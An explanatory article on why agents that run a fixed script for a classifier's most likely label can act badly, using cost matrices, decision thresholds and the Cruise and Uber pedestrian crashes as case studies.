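# Agents that choose a scripted action from an uncertain classification

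## What does it mean for an agent to pick a script from a label?

Many automated systems decide what to do in two steps. First, a program called a classifier assigns a single category, the label, to the data from the system's sensors or logs. The system then runs the script, a course of action that its designers fixed in advance for that label. Security teams call a script a "playbook". A label and its script together make one branch. An "agent" here is anything that perceives and then acts, from a delivery robot to a chatbot.

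Very different systems use this design. In robotaxis run by the US company Cruise, a subsystem detected collisions and chose a response, in many cases pulling over out of traffic and in others staying put, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* in the files of NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Security teams use SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platforms, which collect and analyse logs and also respond to alerts automatically, according to *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, ACSC. ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's usual hours of activity, and if so applies stricter content rules, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

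### From sensor data to script

For example, the field-tested driverless shuttle bus in *WATonoBus* (2023) has a few scripts. It can go or stop in normal driving and at intersections; pull over, merge and operate its doors at bus stops; and make an emergency stop when no other script applies.

Suppose a shuttle with that menu comes upon a pale shape on the road, either a crouching person or an empty plastic bag. The sensor data are camera pixels and laser returns. From these the classifier produces a posterior, meaning the probability of each possible true state given what the agent has observed. If one in ten such shapes on this road is a person, and the readings are 21 times as likely to come from a person as from a bag, then Bayes' rule gives

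P(person | readings) = (0.1 × 21) / (0.1 × 21 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.7.

Most real classifiers don't do this calculation explicitly. A neural network typically outputs scores that add up to one, and its designers treat them as posterior probabilities.

Next the agent needs a rule for turning probabilities into a label, and usually it picks the most likely one. At 70% person and 30% bag, the shuttle picks "person" and runs its stop script, and the 30% has no further effect. With two labels, this rule sets a threshold of 50%, the probability at which the agent switches scripts. Designers can choose a different threshold. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the formula in *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, gives a threshold of 4/(4+1), or 80%.

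Figures like "four times as much" come from a cost matrix, a table of the harm from running each script in each true state. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a credit-card example in which refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount of the purchase.

All of this depends on the probabilities being right, at least on average. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the cases it rates at 80% turn out positive. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) notes that calibration does not control the individual probabilities within such a group. For example, a classifier could give 80% to each of ten shapes, eight of them people, and be calibrated without being able to tell which eight.

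### What the label leaves out

Elkan writes that predicting a class "means acting as if" that class were the true one. With its threshold at 50%, the shuttle therefore stops in exactly the same way at 51% as at 99%, and it drives on at 49%.

If one shape in ten on a road is a person, a 49% posterior probability that a shape is a person requires readings about 8.6 times as likely to come from a person as from a bag. For 51% the ratio is about 9.4, and for 99% it is 891. The 8% increase in the ratio between 49% and 51% changes the agent's action completely, but the further 95-fold increase to reach 99% doesn't change it at all.

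The label also leaves out the less likely states. The most likely of two states always has a probability of at least 50%, but with five states it can have a probability of only 25%, and the agent then runs a script for a situation it is probably not in.

In the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out that once a detector has committed to a detection, later stages have fewer chances to correct its miscalibration or recover evidence it missed. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, makes passing on uncertainty along with the best estimate a design requirement for perception. Planning software that receives a position without an error range is more likely to treat the position as certain.

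An agent can instead keep the whole posterior until it acts. For each script i it works out the expected cost

L(i) = Σⱼ P(j | x) C(i, j),

where x is the observation, j runs over the possible true states and C(i, j) is the entry in the cost matrix. It then runs the script with the lowest total. An agent can also do without a menu and adjust its action by degrees. The table compares these designs with the label-driven shuttle, supposing that a needless stop costs 1, hitting a person costs 1,000, correct choices cost nothing, and the gradual agent reduces its speed from 20 km/h in proportion to the probability of a person.

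| Probability of a person | Most likely label | Lowest expected cost | Gradual adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Drive on | Drive on | 20 km/h |
| 49% | Drive on | Stop | 10.2 km/h |
| 51% | Stop | Stop | 9.8 km/h |
| 99% | Stop | Stop | 0.2 km/h |

Where an agent switches scripts matters more than how abruptly it switches. The expected-cost agent also switches abruptly, at a posterior of about 0.1%, but both scripts have the same expected cost at that point, so a slightly wrong posterior does little harm. The label-driven shuttle switches at 50%, where the expected costs are far apart. At 49% it still drives on, with an expected cost of 490, compared with 0.51 for stopping.

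Gradual adjustment is ordinary practice lower down in the same machines. A PID controller, one of the most widely used kinds, sets its command by

u(t) = K_P e(t) + K_I ∫ e(τ) dτ + K_D de(t)/dt,

where e is the gap between target and measurement and the three K's are fixed gains. The first term responds to the present error, the next to its accumulated history and the last to its trend. With sensible gains, a speed reading that is slightly off moves the throttle slightly. Gammelli and colleagues describe something similar for sensors in a rainstorm: the vehicle gives its camera less weight as the camera's readings stop fitting, leans on radar, and restores the camera's weight when the rain clears. At no point does it have to declare the camera broken.

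Some choices have no middle option, however. A vehicle that averages "pass on the left" and "pass on the right" hits the obstacle, and a bank cannot half-refuse a payment. The gradual shuttle in the table is still moving towards what may be a person at 10 km/h, which is acceptable only if it can check again in time. Continuous control can also fail. *Physical AI* describes a robot that controls its position precisely but damages a fragile object because nothing monitors the contact force.

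### State machines and behaviour trees

Engineers were reducing the world to labels well before they had modern classifiers. The classic form is the finite-state machine, which models a system that can be in only one of a fixed number of states at a time. It consists of a finite set of states S, a set of possible inputs I, a set of outputs O, a starting state, a function n(s, i) that gives the next state, and an output function, which is o(s, i) in the common "Mealy" version.

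Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a parking gate whose states are Down, Raising, Up and Lowering. If the gate is Down and the input CAR_DETECTED arrives, the next state is Raising and the output is RAISE. When the input GATE_AT_TOP arrives, the state becomes Up and the output is HOLD. A regular clock signal, TICK, makes the motor keep raising in one state and hold still in another, so the gate's action depends on its current state as well as the latest input.

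CAR_DETECTED has no probability attached. A detector has already classified the scene as containing a car or not, and the definition has no way to represent uncertainty about that result. Designers can add a state for "probably a car", but as Gammelli and colleagues observe, the framework offers no principled way to update such a belief and no built-in measure of whether one action is better than another.

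According to *Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles Using a Hierarchical Behavior-Based Arbitration Scheme* (2020), most of the vehicles that succeeded in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition held in 2007, or in early test rides on public roads chose their behaviour this way, using state machines in which each state stood for one manoeuvre or driving mode. As a state machine grows, adding a new situation gets harder, because it can need transitions to and from many existing states. Video-game programmers built large repertoires of behaviour before roboticists did, and they found their state machines hard to extend and reuse (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, 2020).

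Their answer was the behaviour tree. It moves the switching logic out of the individual states and into a tree, which the software evaluates, or "ticks", repeatedly. Each node in the tree returns success, failure or running. A "sequence" node works through its children until one fails, and a "fallback" node tries them until one succeeds. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), a textbook, gives the example of a robot placing a ball. If the ball slips from its grip, the next evaluation detects this, and the robot abandons *Place Ball* and goes back to *Pick Ball* or *Find Ball*.

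*Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) tested both designs with the same low-level robot skills on the same task of fetching and delivering objects, in simulation and then on a real robot. The robot behaved the same way under either design, but the effort of adding a behaviour grows with the size of a fault-tolerant state machine and stays constant in a tree. The identical behaviour is the more relevant result for wrong labels. A tree's condition nodes return only success or failure, so they do not pass on the posterior, and neither does the parking gate's input. Frequent ticking does let a tree recover once the label is correct.

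### Why designers use scripts anyway

People can inspect a fixed menu of scripts. A team can test a pull-over script hundreds of times on a closed track without reproducing the crash that would trigger it. Iovino, Förster and colleagues credit behaviour trees in particular with this property, because each block is independent of the rest. Small state machines have the added advantage of allowing formal verification, a mathematical proof that the machine cannot enter certain states.

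The same structure helps regulators describe a system. The recall report on Cruise could explain the post-collision design in a few lines, naming the part that chose and the responses it could choose from. The structure also helps investigators after an accident, because they can check which label the software assigned and which script followed. According to NHTSA's file, the Cruise car pulled over because the software wrongly characterised the collision as lateral. Systems that learn a direct mapping from sensor input to action, which are becoming more common in robotics, have no separate step of this kind to examine.

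Looking up a script is also faster than working out a plan because it takes far less computation. A planner that occasionally needs two seconds may be useless for avoiding a collision. State machines save further computation by acting only when an event arrives, whereas behaviour trees need constant re-evaluation, as *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) notes. A review of driving software, *Decision-Making Technology for Autonomous Vehicles Learning-Based Methods, Applications and Future Outlook* (2021), reports that rule-based methods have modest hardware needs and strong interpretability but poor robustness in changing traffic. In security, scripts mostly help with volume. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Knowledge* (2025) reports that playbooks let a team handle more incidents and handle them faster.

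These are good reasons, but they apply mainly to the scripts. Testing each script alone doesn't test the choice between them, and switching from one to another can itself be hazardous. *Physical AI* includes a result from control theory that a machine can be stable in each of its modes and still become unstable when it switches between them. In security, *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) cautions that selecting a playbook does not make its action safe, particularly when the evidence is incomplete. A script that blocks a network address can work in every test and still, when many users share that address, cut off all of them along with the attacker.

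## What happens when a vehicle acts on a wrong or unstable label?

In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi misclassified a collision with a pedestrian, carried out the action scripted for that wrong label, and dragged her along the road. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman crossing the road. It had kept changing its label for her and never predicted her path correctly.

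### The Cruise collision, second by second

Just before 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi waited at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets, next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars entered the junction. A woman was crossing at the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's, and the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The engineering consultancy Exponent used the robotaxi's data to reconstruct what happened next, in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. The times below are measured from when the robotaxi touched her.

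The Nissan struck the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. It carried her on its hood and roof, then threw her into the robotaxi's lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi's software had tracked her correctly as a pedestrian until the Nissan hit her. Within a second of that impact, the tracking became intermittent, and the last correct classification came 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi made contact. The robotaxi still braked 0.25 seconds before contact because its sensors detected something ahead, but this only slowed it from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

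At 0 seconds, the front bumper hit her. Cruise's software ranked collisions by how likely they were to injure someone, based partly on the type of object and partly on whether it had struck the front, rear, left or right of the car. To find the point of impact, the software used the object's last tracked position. But by then the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, could detect only one of her legs, which was raised and bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and labelled the collision a side impact.

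The left front wheel ran over the woman at 0.23 seconds, and the car stopped at 1.78 seconds. Because the car had labeled the collision a side impact, its script was an "outermost lane stop", which meant moving to the edge of the road before stopping. A "front" label would have triggered an emergency stop instead. At 1.83 seconds the car set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

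The software never recognised a person under the car. At 3.8 seconds the traction control intervened because her body was resisting the car's motion. The left rear wheel was also turning out of step with the other three, and at 5.8 seconds the accumulated difference put the car into a "degraded state", Cruise's category for malfunctions. This triggered a stop, which ended at 8.8 seconds. Exponent calls the stop immediate. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer who reads the same evidence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that it took three seconds, which better fits Cruise's own definition of the degraded state, in which the car slows down gradually.

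Dan Luu, who writes about software engineering, reports in his notes on the investigation that the car's systems had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor. Exponent found no sign of a sensor fault. So a second wrong label, "broken sensor", happened to trigger a better script than the first one had. Without it, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet.

### How much of the harm came from the label?

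Exponent names the side-impact label as the root cause of the car's second movement, the pullover. The label can't explain the pedestrian's earlier injuries, because the bumper and front wheel had already hit her before the choice of script made any difference. Whether the car could have avoided hitting her is disputed. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But its own figures show that braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in the lane, would have avoided her completely. Koopman argues from this that the car reacted more slowly than it could have, and that even somewhat later braking might have made the impact less severe. He also thinks the pullover "undoubtedly led to a severe increase in pedestrian injury".

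The lost tracking was harmful because the software no longer had the pedestrian's correct position and worked out the point of impact from the wrong location. Losing the label "pedestrian" did not change what the car did after the collision, because the software took the sensible precaution of treating every struck object as a vulnerable person unless it was a motor vehicle or something similarly large.

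The car's map also had the wrong outer edge for the lane where the car first stopped. The car was already in the outermost lane, which was all the pullover script required, but because of the map error the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the wrong label. Cruise described the map error as a contributing factor rather than a leading cause of the movement. That slightly understates the error's role, since correcting the map might have been enough to prevent the dragging.

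Nothing in the sequence Exponent reconstructed for Cruise required the car to locate the woman before it moved. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a left-side camera from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car but neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent writes that an alert human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

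The car chose to pull over because of the label, and that wrong choice was enough to drag someone because the check was missing. Labels and maps will both sometimes be wrong, and as Koopman says of the map, a system like this has to be robust to inevitable errors. A car that weighed expected costs, the approach the next section examines, might also have stayed still even while rating a side impact as the more likely explanation.

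### The recall

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 units of its driverless system. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the company's count, its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. At one such collision per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in five million miles is 39%, so the crash would be unremarkable. At one per 100 million miles, the chance is 5%, so the crash would have taken a fair amount of bad luck.

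The remedy was an update that changed how the software responded after a collision. Cruise reported that the car would have remained stationary on 2 October with the update. *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, records that Cruise had already sent the update to its supervised test cars and would install it on the driverless ones before they returned to service.

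Cruise's statement covers a single crash, and there is little other evidence about how well the new response worked. By the time the regulator closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations and none of its driving software was running on public roads, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). According to the same document, investigators reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians and found five collisions, three of them with injuries. The old response had therefore rarely been tested on the road, so ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal that one branch of the post-collision software was dangerous.

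### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 44 mph in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board obtained the system's records, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software labelled her and where it expected her to go.

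| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
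| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time, when the SUV was still about 350 feet away, but the software predicted her path incorrectly. It based its predictions on the goal associated with an object's label and on the object's tracking history, the earlier positions from which it could work out direction and speed. It normally predicted that an object labelled as a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, while it gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history.

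Suppose an object is six metres to the left of a car's lane and moving towards it at 1.5 metres per second. Two position readings are enough to show that the object will reach the lane in four seconds. If the label changes between the readings and the software ignores the earlier reading, it has only one position and can't calculate a speed. In Tempe this happened repeatedly, and after most of the changes the software predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software used the goal it assigned to a "vehicle" or "bicycle" and predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it.

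A correct label would have helped only if it had also stayed the same. Uber's software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it kept detecting the person and labelling them as a pedestrian. It never gave that label to the woman the car hit. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block, and the company trained them for it.

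Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every predicted path lay outside the SUV's lane, so every label led to the same action, which was to drive on. The changing labels therefore did not make the SUV brake and accelerate erratically.

### One second without braking

The software finally placed her in the SUV's path and registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then hold back braking for one second. The company worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, and it wanted time for the software to verify the hazard or for the operator to take over. The operator got no alert when that second began. When it ended, the software would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact. It did the latter,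 and the SUV hit her at about 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's speed figures indicates how much the wait affected the impact speed. When the emergency began, the SUV was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the woman. Uber capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could build up at 5 metres per second cubed. If the SUV had braked at once within both limits, it would still have hit her at 30 mph or more. With the higher build-up limit that Uber allowed after the crash, 20 metres per second cubed, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s.

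Removing the one-second delay would have helped little without other changes to the braking. The four seconds before it mattered more, because the software had detected an object but kept discarding the evidence of where it was heading. Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on and braking from 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of 20 variations on the woman's movement, the slower car gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

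The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. That finding is reasonable for a test vehicle that depended on a human to intervene, but it doesn't make the software's failure any less important for a vehicle with nobody at the wheel.

### Checking before a script starts

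The most direct remedy for what happened in San Francisco is to check preconditions, which are facts that must be true before a script may start. The agent would run a script only if the classifier has chosen that script's label and the agent has confirmed every precondition. For this case, Koopman proposes the precondition that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath the vehicle, should be unambiguous before the vehicle moves at all.

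The word "unambiguous" matters when the agent has no information. A car that can't sense what is under it will pass a check that only requires its sensors not to have found a person there. If the check instead requires the car to establish that nobody is there, the car will fail and stay where it is. In the Cruise case, the trouble was that the software was not tracking any pedestrian in the way.

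A check also needs evidence other than the label that selected the script, or it will repeat the mistake. The robotaxi had such evidence. It had begun tracking the woman 38 seconds before the collision, then lost track of her a few feet away. Running over her had triggered the anti-lock brakes, and a camera had her legs in view. Any of these would have been a reason to stay put, even with the side-impact label unchanged.

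The agent should keep checking the script's preconditions while it runs, since one can turn out to be false after the start. In San Francisco, the traction control intervened at 3.8 seconds, but the car did not enter its degraded state until two seconds later. A script that stopped when the car met unexpected resistance could have ended the dragging sooner.

Agents other than cars can use checks like this too. When the security script in the previous section blocks a network address, it blocks everyone who uses that address, so it could first look up how many users share it.

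The drawback is that the agent will sometimes fail to act when acting would have been fine. A robotaxi that stays put after a collision blocks a lane, and Koopman suggests that public anger over stranded robotaxis may have pushed Cruise towards moving its cars quickly. He would accept a brief wait for remote staff to look at the scene. If the rule had applied only after a car hit a person, it would have added little obstruction, because NHTSA found just five such collisions in Cruise's records. A check that blocked every routine lane change would obstruct traffic much more.

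### Keeping the history when the label changes

After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it kept using an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. The software then predicted the object's path from all of its previous locations and the possible goals for its current label. Uber also added crossing mid-block to the possible goals for a pedestrian.

Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. According to the NTSB, the new version labelled the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the road, began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, and avoided her. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own simulation, and the software included several changes. Because the newer software got the label right early on, the test can't be used to tell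 how much the preserved history would have helped with the old, unstable labels.

Keeping an object's position history after its label changes can also mislead the vehicle. Sometimes the label changes because the tracking has jumped from one object to another, say from a cyclist to a parked car behind, and the old positions then belong to a different object. A designer can check for this by comparing the new position with where the old track was heading. If they match, it is probably the same object, whatever the label.

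The same idea applies when an object disappears altogether. Koopman describes the robotaxi's behaviour in San Francisco as consistent with "forgetting" that a pedestrian was nearby. Another car had just knocked her down a few feet away, and a person in that position does not leave the scene within two seconds. If the software had kept her last known position, with a margin of uncertainty that widened over time, her possible locations would have included the road in front of the car and then the space beneath it.

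### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

Labels often flicker because the probability behind them hovers around the threshold. Hysteresis deals with this by using two thresholds, a higher one for starting a script and a lower one for stopping it. Between the two, the agent keeps doing what it was already doing. Similarly, a household thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that the boiler doesn't start and stop every few seconds at 20.

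Suppose the script for a hazard is initially off, and five successive readings put the hazard's probability at 0.65, 0.72, 0.55, 0.68 and 0.38. The table compares a single threshold of 0.6 with a pair of thresholds that start the script at 0.7 and stop it at 0.4.

| Reading | Probability | One threshold at 0.6 | Start at 0.7, stop at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | Switches on | Stays off |
| 2 | 0.72 | Stays on | Switches on |
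| 3 | 0.55 | Switches off | Stays on |
| 4 | 0.68 | Switches on | Stays on |
| 5 | 0.38 | Switches off | Switches off |
| Total switches | | 4 | 2 |

Using a pair of thresholds delays the response. The script starts at the second reading instead of the first, so the shuttle in the previous section, travelling at 20 km/h and taking a reading every half-second, would cover another 2.8 metres before responding. The script can also stop late. If the hazard had really gone by the third reading, the script would have run for two more readings. A probability that settles at 0.65 never starts the script, although a single threshold at 0.6 would have started it immediately.

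A designer can choose whether the delay comes before the scripted action starts or before it stops. For a script that brakes for a person, the starting threshold might be 0.2 and the stopping threshold 0.05. On the same five readings, the vehicle would brake at the first and keep braking throughout, so the delay would come before it drives off again, which is usually better.

Uber's one-second pause before braking was also a way to wait out false alarms, but a cruder one, because its length didn't depend on the strength of the evidence. After the crash, Uber shortened the pause in stages and then removed it, and reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. But by then the company had cut its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph and was driving a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence on whether the pause had been preventing such braking at the old speed.

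Hysteresis alone would not have prevented either vehicle's error. In San Francisco, the software classified the point of impact only once, at the moment of collision, so there was no series of readings to stabilize. In Tempe, a steadier label would have preserved the tracking history even under Uber's old rules. But if the label had settled on "vehicle", the software would probably have kept predicting that the woman would travel along the next lane.

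## Why can the most likely label pick the wrong script?

The most likely label is the best single guess about what has happened, but it can be a poor basis for action because it doesn't reflect how much harm each kind of mistake would do. One kind may do a thousand times as much harm as another.

A hypothetical car has just been in a collision, and someone may be trapped underneath it. The car has two scripts, pulling over and staying put. Pulling over has a loss of 0 if nobody is there and 1,000 if someone is. Staying put has a loss of 1 if nobody is there, because the car blocks a lane needlessly, and 0 if someone is. These figures are made up, and the next section covers how to find real ones. The car estimates a 5% chance that someone is there.

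| Script | Nobody there (95%) | Someone there (5%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull over | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

"Nobody there" is 19 times as likely as the alternative, so a car that acts on the most likely label pulls over. In 100 collisions like this one, it would drag about five people. A car that stayed put would needlessly block a lane about 95 times, but on these figures, all those blocked lanes together would do roughly a fiftieth as much harm as dragging five people.

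### Deriving the threshold

The last column of the table sums each script's costs, weighted by their probabilities as in the first section, and the agent should run the script with the smallest total. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) points out that an agent that does this in every case has the lowest possible average cost over all cases. This holds only if the agent's probabilities are right, which a later section examines.

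With two scripts, the rule reduces to a threshold. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car. Staying put is better when

p C(stay, someone) + (1 − p) C(stay, nobody) < p C(pull over, someone) + (1 − p) C(pull over, nobody).

Collecting the terms gives

(1 − p) a < p b,

where a = C(stay, nobody) − C(pull over, nobody) is the extra cost of needless caution, and b = C(pull over, someone) − C(stay, someone) is the extra cost of missing the danger. The two sides are equal at

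p* = a / (a + b).

Here a is 1 and b is 1,000, so the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Pulling over is right only if the chance that someone is there is below that threshold.

The threshold moves whenever the costs do, and in some jobs they differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. Together with the costs in the first section, this makes the threshold for refusing a payment of x dollars

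p* = (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

The bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. An agent that uses one probability cutoff to label all payments "fraudulent" or "legitimate" will choose the wrong action for many of them, even with a good classifier.

### When is the most likely label good enough?

The two-script threshold is 50% only if a equals b. *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the argument for any number of labels. If every wrong label costs the same amount λ, the expected cost of choosing label k is λ times the probability that k is wrong, or λ(1 − P(k)). This cost is lowest for the most likely label.

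The most likely label always leads to the best script if the gap between a wrong script's outcome and the right one's is the same for every wrong script in every true state, even if outcomes are better overall in some states than in others. If that gap varies, there are some probabilities at which the most likely label doesn't lead to the best script.

Software often picks the more likely label by default. In scikit-learn, a popular Python library, two-label classifiers switch labels at a probability of 0.5 unless the user changes the threshold, according to the library's guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*. A designer who keeps this default treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, even without writing down a cost matrix.

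To test how much the choice matters, Chan and colleagues took a neural network trained to label every pixel of a street scene and changed only the rule for turning its probabilities into labels. One cost matrix treated all mistakes alike, another prioritized other road users, and a third prioritized the car's own passenger. The table gives their results for people in the part of the image that usually shows the road.

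| Cost matrix | Person pixels found | "Person" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes equal | 95.0% | 89.9% |
| Other road users first | 99.8% | 41.1% |
| Passenger first | 70.1% | 93.9% |

When the error weights put road users first, the network missed about one person pixel in 500 instead of one in 20, but most of the pixels it labeled "person" were false alarms. Chan and colleagues chose the weights ad hoc and measured pixels rather than braking, so the results don't show which weights would make a car safest. They do show that a designer can change the labels a car's network assigns without retraining it.

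In milder cases the most likely label does nearly as well. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2025) compared the expected-cost rule with common rules of thumb on trained image classifiers. For most of the paper's cost measures, the expected-cost rule reduced errors or improved scores by only 1% to 5%. When a classifier is nearly certain, any sensible rule gives the same answer. Blurring the images made the classifiers less sure and widened the gap between the rules.

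Their penalty for a mistake depended on how far apart the two labels were in a tree of categories, so no mistake was anything like 1,000 times as bad as another. Plaud and colleagues cite a proof that, for one penalty of this kind, the most likely label is optimal whenever its probability is above 50%, but in the collision example it is not optimal even at 95%.

### A third possibility

Now suppose the car is electric, carries passengers and has a script for evacuating them. It assigns a probability of 90% to a side impact with nobody underneath, 2% to a person under the car and 8% to a battery fire.

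| Script | Side impact (90%) | Person under car (2%) | Battery fire (8%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull over | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 28 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 300 | 24.9 |
| Evacuate | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.6 |

The most likely label leads to the worst of the three scripts. The best script is evacuation, which belongs to a label with a probability of only 8%. It is best because its loss is never more than 5, whereas each of the other scripts is disastrous in at least one state. If the chance of a person underneath stays at 2%, staying put becomes better than evacuating only when the chance of a fire drops to about 1.3%.

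A script can have the lowest expected cost without being the best script for any single state. Suppose the car could also stay put, unlock its doors and sound a warning, at a cost of 2 after a side impact, 2 with a person underneath and 20 in a fire. The expected cost would be 3.44, lower than for evacuation. But some other script would be better in each of the three states, so a design that assigns each label its best script would never use this one.

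*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* notes that the set of decisions doesn't have to match the set of classes, because decisions are the actions an agent will take. Designers can first list the useful scripts, including those that are merely tolerable in every state, and then work out how bad each one would be in each state.

### The effect of base rates

The right script also depends on the danger's base rate, meaning how common the danger was before the agent looked. Suppose the two-script car's detector finds 90% of trapped people and raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where nobody is there. After a collision, the detector finds nobody.

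If 1 impact in 200 traps someone, then 10,000 impacts trap 50 people, and the detector misses five of them. It also gives a negative reading for about 9,450 of the 9,950 impacts that trap nobody. So the chance that someone is trapped after a negative reading is about 5 in 9,450, or 0.05%. If 1 impact in 50 traps someone, the detector misses 20 people and gives 9,310 correct negative readings, so the chance rises to 0.21%.

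| | 1 impact in 200 traps someone | 1 impact in 50 traps someone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk after a negative reading | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| Expected cost of pulling over | 0.53 | 2.14 |
| Expected cost of staying put | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Better script | Pull over | Stay put |

Both columns have the same detector and the same reading, but the two risks fall on opposite sides of the 0.1% threshold. The better script changes at a base rate of about 1 in 106.

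An alarm raises the risk to 8.3% at the lower base rate and to 27% at the higher one. "Nobody there" is still the more likely label in both cases. A car that calculated these probabilities correctly and then acted on the most likely label would pull over even after an alarm, so the detector would never change what the car does.

It can help to keep the evidence apart from the base rate and the costs. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) writes the two-label rule in a form that does this. In the collision example, the car should stay put if

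P(reading | someone) / P(reading | nobody) > (a / b) × P(nobody) / P(someone).

The left side measures how strongly the reading indicates a person and doesn't depend on base rates or costs. For the negative reading, it is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. The right side is 0.199 at the lower base rate and 0.049 at the higher one. A designer can therefore estimate the left side once and adjust the right side for each place the car will drive.

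Many classifiers provide only a posterior. Elkan proves a formula for converting one that is correct at base rate b into one that is correct at a new base rate b′. In terms of odds, it is

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × [b′ / (1 − b′)] × [(1 − b) / b].

Changing the base rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 multiplies the odds by about four, which raises a probability of 0.05% to 0.21%. The formula holds only if the base rate is the only thing that has changed and trapped people produce the same mix of readings in both places. If the new place is also darker and the detector misses more people there, the corrected figure will still be too low.

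Ignoring base rates can cause large errors. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) applied one detector to three pools of data. In two of them, where 100% and 82% of the items were real positives, about 95% of its alarms were correct on average. In the third, where only 10.5% of the items were real positives, 18% were. Bayes' rule gave 17.7% using that pool's own base rate and detection rate, so the calculation helps explain the drop but is weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast it without new data.

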